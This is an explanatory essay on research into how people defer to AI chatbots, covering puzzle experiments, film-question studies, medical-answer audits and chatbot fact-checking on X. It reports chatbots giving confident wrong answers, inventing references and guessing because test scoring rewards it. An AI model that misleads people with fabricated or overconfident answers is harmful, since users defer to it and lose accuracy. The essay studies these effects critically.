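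A chatbot that was wrong about half the time slightly raised people's average accuracy, to about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. It raised their confidence more. When asked afterwards how sure they were of their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot averaged 77.0 and people without it averaged 65.3. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

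### Time pressure and payment

In Study 2, 485 people solved the puzzles, and about half had only 30 seconds for each. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one randomly placed question, which measured how well they did without help. The time limit reduced accuracy on that question from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot, but people opened the chat on 49.9% of questions with the 30-second limit and 53.9% without it. Those who opened it were no more likely to follow wrong advice under the limit. They followed right advice less often, but Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as incorrect, so some of these people may have run out of time. Consulting a chatbot also takes time, which makes it less attractive to someone with only 30 seconds.

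Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy was still much higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong: 71.3% against 12.1% under the time limit, and 80.0% against 20.4% without it. People who opened the chat once or not at all scored about the same whether it was set to give right or wrong answers.

In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants recruited online were given a reason to be careful: they earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback. The table gives the results for people who opened the chat.

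| People who opened the chat | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Payment and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong rather than more suspicious of all advice. Even with payment and feedback, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers they asked for.

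It is also unclear whether payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. They raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the question people answered without the chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% on questions where the chatbot was wrong. The gap was therefore about 12 points for the unpaid group and 19 points for the paid group. This difference could be due to chance, because each person answered only one question without the chatbot. But people who try harder get more questions right on their own, so wrong advice can turn more right answers into wrong ones.

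Study 3 also measured people's confidence on each question. It averaged 82.2 when the chatbot was available and 77.5 when it wasn't, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, people were more often right when they felt surer.

### A third system of thought

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, a division Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave argue that this division is incomplete because both systems are inside the head, and people now do some of their reasoning with machines. They call reasoning by a machine System 3. In their theory, a person normally moves from intuition to deliberation when she notices a conflict or feels unsure. If a chatbot supplies a fluent answer, she may never feel the doubt that would have led her to deliberate.

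They call the result "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the machine's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a defined task but stays in charge of the reasoning, for example by working out which two numbers to multiply and then using a calculator. It would be surrender to paste in the whole problem and copy the result without looking at it.

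To estimate how common surrender was, Shaw and Nave pooled all the trials in which people opened the chat and the chatbot gave a wrong answer. They counted a trial as surrender if the person gave the chatbot's answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly. Surrender made up 73.2% of these trials and offloading 19.7%. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but were still wrong. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%.

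These labels go beyond what the data can support. A person who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle herself hasn't offloaded anything. A person who thinks hard, makes the usual mistake and so agrees with the chatbot counts as having surrendered. A person who copies a right answer without thinking is left out of the calculation, although that is also surrender under the theory. Because the 73.2% figure counts wrong answers that people accepted, it is a fair measure of overreliance but a poor measure of how often they stopped thinking.

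It is also unclear how much the theory adds to the concept of automation bias, which can describe how students in the flight simulator followed most of the computer's false prompts without invoking a third system. Shaw and Nave reply that automation bias refers to particular errors, while surrender is a broader disposition in which deliberate thinking stops. But their experiments mainly record the errors. They also lack a group that received the same wrong answers from a person or a printed answer key, which would help to show whether the effect is specific to AI. In the investment experiments by Musso and Kappes, human and AI advisers had about the same influence.

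Later writers have mostly adopted the term. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating chatbots as if they were people, says surrender could plausibly result from presenting AI as a competent authority. It adds that people's willingness to take advice seems to depend more on how competent they think the system is than on whether they think it has feelings. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses the idea to explain why generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. It argues that calculators and search engines did not cause a similar loss of knowledge because they left the reasoning to the student. The paper applies the concept but doesn't test it. Students could also have learned less because they practised less, regardless of what they were thinking when they accepted an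 answer.

### Who followed wrong answers most

After the puzzles, participants in all three experiments rated their trust in AI and answered questions about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called "need for cognition". They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Shaw and Nave then compared people who accepted a wrong answer with people who rejected it and got the puzzle right.

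Trust made the biggest difference. For each standard deviation of extra trust (roughly the distance from an average person to someone more trusting than five out of six others), the odds of accepting the wrong answer instead of correcting it were more than four times as high. The same increase in need for cognition cut those odds by about half, and in fluid intelligence by nearly two thirds.

Trust was also the most consistent predictor. In the first two studies, people with more trust opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow it. In Study 1, people who enjoyed thinking (a trait called need for cognition) opened it less, but were not reliably better at resisting wrong advice once they had. In Study 2, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence reliably predicted how often people opened the chat or followed it.

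However, people rated their trust after using the chatbot. Someone who had copied its answers and felt good about the results might have rated it highly for that reason, so some of the link could come from reliance increasing trust. This might partly explain why trust predicted reliance here but not in the London investment experiments.

### Laziness or sensible delegation?

The obvious explanation for these results is that people accepted the chatbot's answers to save the effort of checking them. Following a source that is usually right without checking each answer can still be reasonable, and Shaw and Nave agree that surrender is "not inherently irrational". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) applies a standard from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski to chatbots. By this standard, a person has grounds to treat a source as an authority if she can reasonably judge that it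 is more likely than she is to reach the right answer.

Relying on the chatbot could have been a reasonable choice. Participants working without help were right less than half the time. ChatGPT normally does well on such puzzles, and the experimenters had to secretly instruct it to give wrong answers. Even then, a person who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly better than the unaided group.

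A simple calculation also supports the participants' tendency to accept the chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot is wrong one time in ten and people reject its answers as often as they did in Study 1. In 1,000 consultations, they would reject about 20 of the 100 wrong answers and at best get all 20 right, but they would also replace about 66 of the 900 right answers with wrong ones. They would do better to copy every answer. The same is true at the rejection rates of the people in Study 3 who received payment and feedback. They would gain at most 42 right answers and lose about 70. People might behave differently with a chatbot that reliable, but accepting 80% of wrong answers in a laboratory doesn't show that someone's habits serve her badly outside it.

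The best argument that people deferred out of laziness is that the answers were so easy to check. Adding up the two prices would have caught a wrong answer with almost no risk of rejecting a right one, as would reading the gauges in the flight simulator. But the unpaid group in Study 3 earned nothing extra for being right, so it was hardly foolish of them to save effort on a puzzle that didn't matter, even if it was perhaps lazy.

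Payment could help separate the two explanations, because it gives people a reason to check the answers without changing the chatbot. Study 3 can't separate them, because the people who were paid also got feedback. From the feedback, they could tell that the chatbot was often wrong, and someone delegating sensibly would then override it more often. Shaw and Nave describe the change as a reactivation of deliberate thinking, but people may equally have revised their opinion of the chatbot, or both may have happened.

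In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could ask an AI that was almost always wrong. They could also decline to answer, but rarely did when the AI was available. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no other change. Payment reduced the number of questions on which they asked the AI from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in one experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in another. The share of right answers also rose, from 10% to 17% in the first and from 11% to 16% in the second.

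If people had been convinced that the AI knew better than they did, paying them should have made them ask it more often, or at least as often. They asked it less, which suggests that some of the unpaid reliance came from not caring enough to think. But the effect was modest, and the paid participants still asked the AI about most of the questions. Saving effort is probably part of the explanation but not the largest part, unless bigger payments would have changed behaviour much more.

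Marcoccia and colleagues make a useful criticism of research on reliance. Following AI advice is usually rational, they argue, so it is hard to count as a failure of judgment. They say their own design avoids this problem because no one could sensibly delegate to an AI that is nearly always wrong. But whether it is sensible to consult a source depends on what a person could know beforehand. The participants didn't know the AI was nearly always wrong, and most people's experience of chatbots would have led them to expect better.

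The other results do less to separate the explanations:

| Result in Shaw and Nave | If people were saving effort | If people were delegating sensibly |
|---|---|---|
| No more chat use under time pressure | Somewhat surprising, though asking also takes time | Somewhat surprising, for the same reason |
| Higher confidence with the chatbot | Expected if people mistake an easy answer for a good one | Expected if they think the source is reliable |
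| More trust, more following | Possible, if trust excuses people from checking | Expected |
| Lower fluid intelligence, more following | Expected if checking takes them more effort | Expected, since they are less likely to be right alone |
| Less enjoyment of thinking, more following | Expected | Not expected |

Only the last row clearly favours effort-saving, and it is the one for which the separate studies gave patchy support.

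People may also defer because they look for signs of reliability and the signs mislead them. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) calls this misinformed deference, and distinguishes it from accepting an answer because that is easiest. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its right and wrong answers with the same confidence and a similar short explanation. A participant who accepted a wrong answer after reading its explanation and finding it clear would have made some effort, but would end up with the same answer as someone who accepted it without reading the explanation.

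Research on moral advice suggests that many people don't read chatbot answers closely. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had people discuss everyday dilemmas with a language model that gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd ones may have put people off. If people treat puzzles the same way, they would notice a nonsensical explanation but miss the error in a plausible one. Shaw and Nave tested only plausible wrong answers. People might well have rejected wrong answers far more often if nobody would find them tempting, such as a ball that costs 80 cents.

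What we can learn from the puzzles about factual questions is limited, because the wrong answers matched people's first hunch, whereas a chatbot's mistake about a drug or a vaccine may contradict what the user already believes. The contradiction gives her a reason to hesitate, but she would have the same reason if the chatbot were right and she were wrong. She also can't check the answer by adding up two prices, as she could with a puzzle, so she has to decide how far to trust her own belief.

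## Questions on which people should have said "I don't know"

Someone who trusts neither her own belief nor the chatbot's answer can also decline to answer. Shaw and Nave scored their puzzles only as right or wrong, so we can't tell from their results how often people would have declined. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues released five experiments with 3,132 people that measured this.

### Six questions about films

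Every participant got the same six questions. They were about the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in the Asterix stories, how Agatha wears her hair in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, the team's colours in *Bend It Like Beckham*, Monica's vehicle in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, because language models learn largely from online text and tend to make up details that are missing from it.

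Participants typed their own answers and could decline any question. Two of the researchers counted "I don't know", blanks and random typing as withholding, and a hesitant "green?" as an answer.

The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun. It answered live in the first experiment and failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In the later experiments, participants saw one of three stored answers from the same model, chosen at random. For the pirate ship, the stored answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. The correct answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

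Copying every answer would have helped slightly in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In this study, only one of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle is green, matched the answer key. Someone who copied every answer could expect to get about 6% right, so deferring did not help on average. But participants couldn't know this, so the study shows that deferring did harm, but not that it was foolish.

Models invent such answers partly because of how developers test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most standard tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that says "I don't know" when it doesn't know. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates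 in three attempts. Asking again is an easy way to catch a guess, since someone who gets a boar and then a crocodile knows that at least one is wrong, but the film participants saw only one answer per question.

### How often people withheld an answer

In the first two experiments, one group could ask the AI about any question and the other had no AI. Studies 2 to 4 also varied payment. Half the participants won or lost 10 cents on each answer they gave, and withholding an answer cost nothing. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries do in search engines.

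| Experiment | Withheld, no AI | Withheld, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
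| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Advice that people hadn't asked for reduced withholding about as much as advice they had requested.

In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 75.9 in the group with AI, compared with 29.6 in the group without it, but the share of correct answers was lower, at 10% compared with 28%. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study led by Aalto University in which people using ChatGPT also overestimated how well they had done.

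Press reports made the result look simpler than it was by combining figures from different studies. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) listed a fall in withholding from 44% to 3%, a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% and a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%. The withholding figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures come from Study 2, where withholding started at only 17%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged people in Study 2 to guess.

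Access to an outside source can make people more willing to admit ignorance. University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* reports that about 100 people answering general-knowledge questions were about 5% more likely to say they didn't know when they had internet access. But Risko explains in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions* that people with access then had to look up whatever they said they didn't know. Saying "I don't know" therefore led them to the answer, whereas the film participants could read the AI's answer before responding.

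### When an answer is worth giving

Under the payment rule in the film experiments, a person whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to earn

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

This is more than zero only if p is above 0.5, so she should answer only when she is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses k times as many points as a right answer gains, the threshold rises to k / (k + 1). If k is 9, she should answer only if she is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring language models this way and stating the threshold in the question.

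Psychologists had already used penalties for wrong answers to study human memory. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions. When the students had to write an answer to every question, they got 47% right. They then took the test again with the option to skip questions, gaining one shekel for each right answer and losing one for each wrong answer, and 76% of the answers they gave were right. When a mistake cost ten shekels, the figure was 88%, slightly short of the 91% needed to break even.

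The film participants were less successful, even without AI. In the paid groups without AI, between 42% and 45% of the answers people gave were right. They needed 50% to break even, which they could also have done by leaving all six questions blank. In Study 3, for example, the paid group without AI got 27% of the questions right, declined to answer 41% and got 32% wrong, so they would lose about 3 cents over six questions under the payment rule. The paid group with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, a loss of about 36 cents. The losses without AI and with it were 7 and 38 cents in Study 2, and 4 and 39 cents in Study 4.

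The AI cost people money in two ways. When it led them to give a wrong answer, those who would otherwise have withheld an answer lost 10 cents, and those who would otherwise have been right were 20 cents worse off. Reduced withholding accounts for about 60% of the gap in earnings between the two groups in Study 3 and a little over a third in Study 2.

The unpaid groups are harder to interpret because they lost nothing by answering wrongly. By the same arithmetic, their threshold for answering was zero, so they might as well have guessed every time. Some people may also have left blanks because they couldn't be bothered to think of an answer, and the AI gave them something easy to type. The paid groups are better evidence, and withholding fell sharply there too.

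### More confidence or a lower threshold?

Confidence data from Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people with AI answered because they thought they were probably right. In Study 2, the paid group with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, well above the 50 at which answering starts to pay. If they meant those ratings as probabilities, they were mostly right to answer, given what they believed. Marcoccia and colleagues instead suggest that people lower their threshold for answering once they have a fluent reply in front of them.

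The paid group without AI behaved less consistently. Their average confidence was 37.7, yet they answered 79% of the questions. If they had answered only when they were at least 50% sure, their average confidence would have been at least 39, even with zero confidence on every question they didn't answer. So at least some of them answered questions they thought they would probably get wrong.

Koriat and Goldsmith separate two steps in deciding whether to answer. In monitoring, people judge how likely their best answer is to be right. In control, they compare that judgement with a threshold. On these figures, people with the AI went wrong mainly in monitoring, since they were about 74% confident but only 17% correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same distinction for machines: a scoring rule can reward a model for withholding an answer when its confidence is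 low, but doesn't ensure that the model's confidence is accurate.

This explanation rests on a single experiment, and people gave their ratings after answering, when they may have wanted to justify their answers. But if the explanation is correct, reminding people that they are allowed to say "I don't know" would do little good unless they first became less sure of the AI's answer.

### What payment changed

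Before running Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people withhold more, but that AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 2, payment had no reliable effect on withholding with or without AI. In case participants had forgotten the rule, the researchers repeated it before every question in Study 3. Payment then raised withholding by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, but the gap between these two increases could easily be due to chance. In Study 4, payment raised withholding by 6 points with AI, and the 5-point rise without AI was not reliable.

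The researchers compared these effects in percentage points, which can obscure differences between groups when one starts near zero. In Study 3, payment more than quadrupled the rate of withholding with AI and raised it by less than a third without AI. Neither measure provides good evidence that AI weakened the effect of payment.

Payment also made people with AI more accurate. In Studies 2 and 3, this could be because they asked the AI less often. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing its answer, but payment still raised the share they got right from 7% to 14%, so some must have read the answer and rejected it. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked the answers up elsewhere. But in Study 4 payment made no difference to accuracy in the group without AI, who had the same reason to look things up, so most of the AI group's improvement in that study probably came from their own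 judgement.

### A weak model and generous marking

The film questions were hard for Step 3.5 Flash but not for the best models of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on Monica's vehicle, a blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. By the researchers' answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini got the other five right. Claude got the hairstyle, the uniform and the pet right and the turtle wrong. On the pirate ship, it replied that the artist drew a different figurehead from one album to the next, which is hard to mark but may be the most accurate answer.

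A paid participant who copied all six of GPT-5.5's answers would have earned 40 cents. People who copied Step 3.5 Flash's answers lost nearly that much. The researchers chose this weak model to see what people do when advice is bad, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the rate of "I don't know" answers falls as far when the advice is usually right. With a good enough model, that rate ought to fall.

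The marking may also exaggerate how much knowledge people gave up. The answer key accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle and "green" for the turtle, so someone who had seen none of the films could get two of the six questions right by guessing the obvious. People without AI averaged between 1.6 and 2 right answers. A participant who would have written "a car", but wrote "a Fiat 500" after reading that Monica drives one, went from right to wrong without losing any knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people "abandoned answers they knew, or could have reached", but some of those answers were probably guesses.

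### Questions that experts haven't settled

Anyone can settle a film question by watching the film, so "I don't know" describes only the participant's own knowledge. No such check exists for whether a glass of wine is good for the heart. A user who accepts a chatbot's firm answer to that question has less reason to keep looking for better evidence and is unlikely to find out if the answer is wrong.

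Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether moderate drinking harms the heart. Suppose also that the evidence justifies being 60% sure that it doesn't, and that wrongly believing this is three times as bad as rightly believing it is good. She should then believe it only if she is at least 75% sure, so she should withhold judgement. If a confident reply raises her confidence to 80%, she will believe it even though the evidence hasn't changed. She still has to decide whether to drink wine, but if she withholds judgement she can drink it because she likes it rather than for her heart.

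On settled questions, such as whether the measles vaccine causes autism, saying "I don't know" can be a mistake. A chatbot that persuades a doubtful parent to accept the experts' answer has helped her. How often people say "I don't know" would therefore be a poor measure of harm in medicine or science.

To show that the film result carries over, researchers would need a mix of settled and open questions, and experts would have to agree beforehand which are which. "Experts disagree" would count as a correct answer to the open ones. One group would use a current chatbot that made its own mistakes, and a comparison group would use a search engine. The result would carry over if the chatbot group gave more unjustified verdicts on the open questions, or more wrong answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know". If they said "I don't know" less often only on settled questions that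 the chatbot answered correctly, the chatbot would have helped them.

Such an experiment would also need higher stakes than 10 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether a larger penalty would close more of the gap, but their confidence figures give some reason to think it might. Average confidence was about 74, which is high enough to justify answering when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns. It would be too low if a wrong answer did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, as it easily could when the question is whether two drugs are safe together.

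## Disputed claims and chatbots as fact-checkers

A chatbot's accuracy on disputed subjects may differ from its accuracy in general. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller, of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 health questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok. They chose five areas prone to misinformation (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), and two experts in each area rated the answers. BMJ Open published the results in April 2026. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, or 49.6% in all.

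According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, without professional guidance. Experts could therefore mark down an answer for what it left out. They also looked for false balance, in which a chatbot presents scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible. A problematic answer is not necessarily wrong, although headlines such as *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* treated the two as the same.

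The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives two examples: whether 5G causes cancer, and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second question assumes that raw milk has health benefits, so a good answer has to reject that assumption. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended questions and nine from closed questions, which often had one correct answer. Someone who asks a plain yes-or-no question probably runs less risk than the headline figure suggests.

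The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, followed by athletic performance. The woman who asked about wine and her heart was therefore asking about one of their weakest subjects. If half the answers on that subject really were wrong, and she would be right half the time on her own, doubting the chatbot would help her as long as she rejected a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

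### Newer models

The audit tested models that are now old. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT the summer before the audit, so either the ChatGPT label is wrong or that model was already out of date when it was tested.

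Results for later models are better, at least on familiar myths. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (Reis, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 test of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 vaccine myths. The researchers asked each model whether each myth was true and, in a separate prompt, claimed that experts agreed with it and requested supporting evidence. Two medical experts judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth. The researchers work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines, and they took the myths from a list that Germany's public health institute had published with rebuttals. Vaccines were also the subject on which chatbots did best in the audit, so the result is little evidence of how well they answer questions about nutrition.

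Results elsewhere in medicine are mixed. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested chatbots on wrist injuries and found something inaccurate or misleading in eight of 44 answers. Four of the eight came from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. None of the 44 answers was potentially harmful. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, depending on the group of questions.

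Current events are harder, because false stories can circulate before anyone has refuted them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which reporters and the ratings company NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral and the other assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The first page of ordinary search results left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, so a user who relied on search instead would not have been safer.

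Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a worse result than NPR's, from a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The two results are closer than they look, because NPR checked only each answer's gist and central facts, and a long answer can reach the right conclusion but include a wrong date. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after the charity had published articles correcting them.

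### ChatGPT checks the headlines

An early experiment tested whether a chatbot's verdicts help people judge the news. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. In each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by people, some saw ChatGPT's, and some could click to reveal ChatGPT's.

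The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, which was good at spotting false claims but poor at recognising true ones. The table compares people who had to see its verdicts with people who saw no fact-checks.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in share of people who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No reliable change |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No reliable change |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.8 points |
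| False | False | 18 | No reliable change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.1 points |

The fall in the third row is overreliance. But ChatGPT also correctly labelled 18 false headlines as false, and people still believed them about as much as before, which looks like underreliance. The rise in the last row is harder to explain. Perhaps people took "I'm not sure" as mild support because ChatGPT usually answered "false".

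DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. It fell by 4.5 points among people who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts, though the drop could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from six headlines on which belief moved in the wrong direction. Belief in four of the 20 true headlines fell by 12.8 points each, which lowered discernment by about 2.6 points when averaged over all 20. Belief in two of the 20 false headlines rose by 9.1 points each, which lowered it by about another 0.9.

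Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, nearly all of it because people believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines, so it could hardly have matched this gain. The human and AI checks also differed in content, and participants who saw ChatGPT's checks knew it had written them, while those who saw the human checks were told only that they would see fact-checks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people ignore a correct verdict because a machine gave it.

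In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 later models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored how well the models reproduced the ratings, with 1 as a perfect score. Standard models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Extra reasoning improved scores little, and web search improved them moderately. The best model reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

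A model at the low end of that range may have come close on many claims, because calling a claim "half true" when PolitiFact called it "mostly true" scores no better than calling it a lie. At the high end, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary only had to copy the verdict. The high score shows that a chatbot can reliably pass on a human fact-check, which is useful only when somebody has written one.

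### Asking Grok

Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to ask for fact-checks in public by tagging Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which replies under the post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the first three months. In about 18%, the user asked Grok to verify something, and in another 37% the user asked for information. More than three-quarters of the users in the sample appeared only once, and the replies usually reached few people beyond the person who asked.

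Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count of about 1.56 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. They collected 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026, most of them some version of "is this true?". Where Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it called 51.4% of the posts true. If those verdicts are roughly right, people question true posts about as often as false ones, and a fact-checker that only debunks would miss about half of what they need. Professional fact-checkers mostly debunk, and in a database of their work from 39 organisations, 8% of the verdicts were "true".

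A quarter of the requests may have been rhetorical, meant to mock the post's author, but excluding them barely changed the result. The larger problem is that Grok supplied the verdicts. As a check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of the same posts, and it agreed with about four in five of Grok's clear verdicts. That agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because two language models that draw on the same web pages can make the same mistakes.

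*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) is the best source for a comparison with people. In the latest version of the analysis, which Wack and Warren cite, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Either the posts were hard to classify or the professionals applied different standards, so either way a single error rate for Grok has little meaning. Comparing Grok with Perplexity gives a firmer lower limit on errors. The two bots gave opposite verdicts, one "true" and one "false", on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated, so at least one of them must have been wrong on about one post in seven.

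Grok has done worst on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that users turned to Grok as fake footage of strikes flooded X, and that it could give conflicting answers about the same material. In the 2026 conflict, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers. Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* strongly advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story, but accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts.

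Whether to accept Grok's answer also depends on the alternative, which for most posts was the reader's own guess. On X's Community Notes, volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them, but only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample ever displayed a note. The typical note appeared seven hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answered in about a minute. Volunteers may also be writing fewer notes because of Grok. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes an analysis by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that activity on Community Notes fell below its previous trend in the three months after Grok arrived. If chatbots check claims best when they can copy a human fact-check, fewer notes would eventually make them worse at checking claims too.

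People do change their minds in response to these verdicts. Renault and colleagues showed fact-checks from the two bots to 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently, which did not happen with Perplexity. Republicans also made more of the requests to Grok, and Democrats more of those to Perplexity. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a developer can give a chatbot a political slant through what its answers emphasise, as He, Horne and Nevo (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. But a person who accepts or rejects verdicts according to the party she associates with the bot will reject many correct ones.

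### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best evidence in favour of deferring to chatbots on disputed claims comes from a study of people who were likely to resist. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against the theory and could respond to their evidence. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

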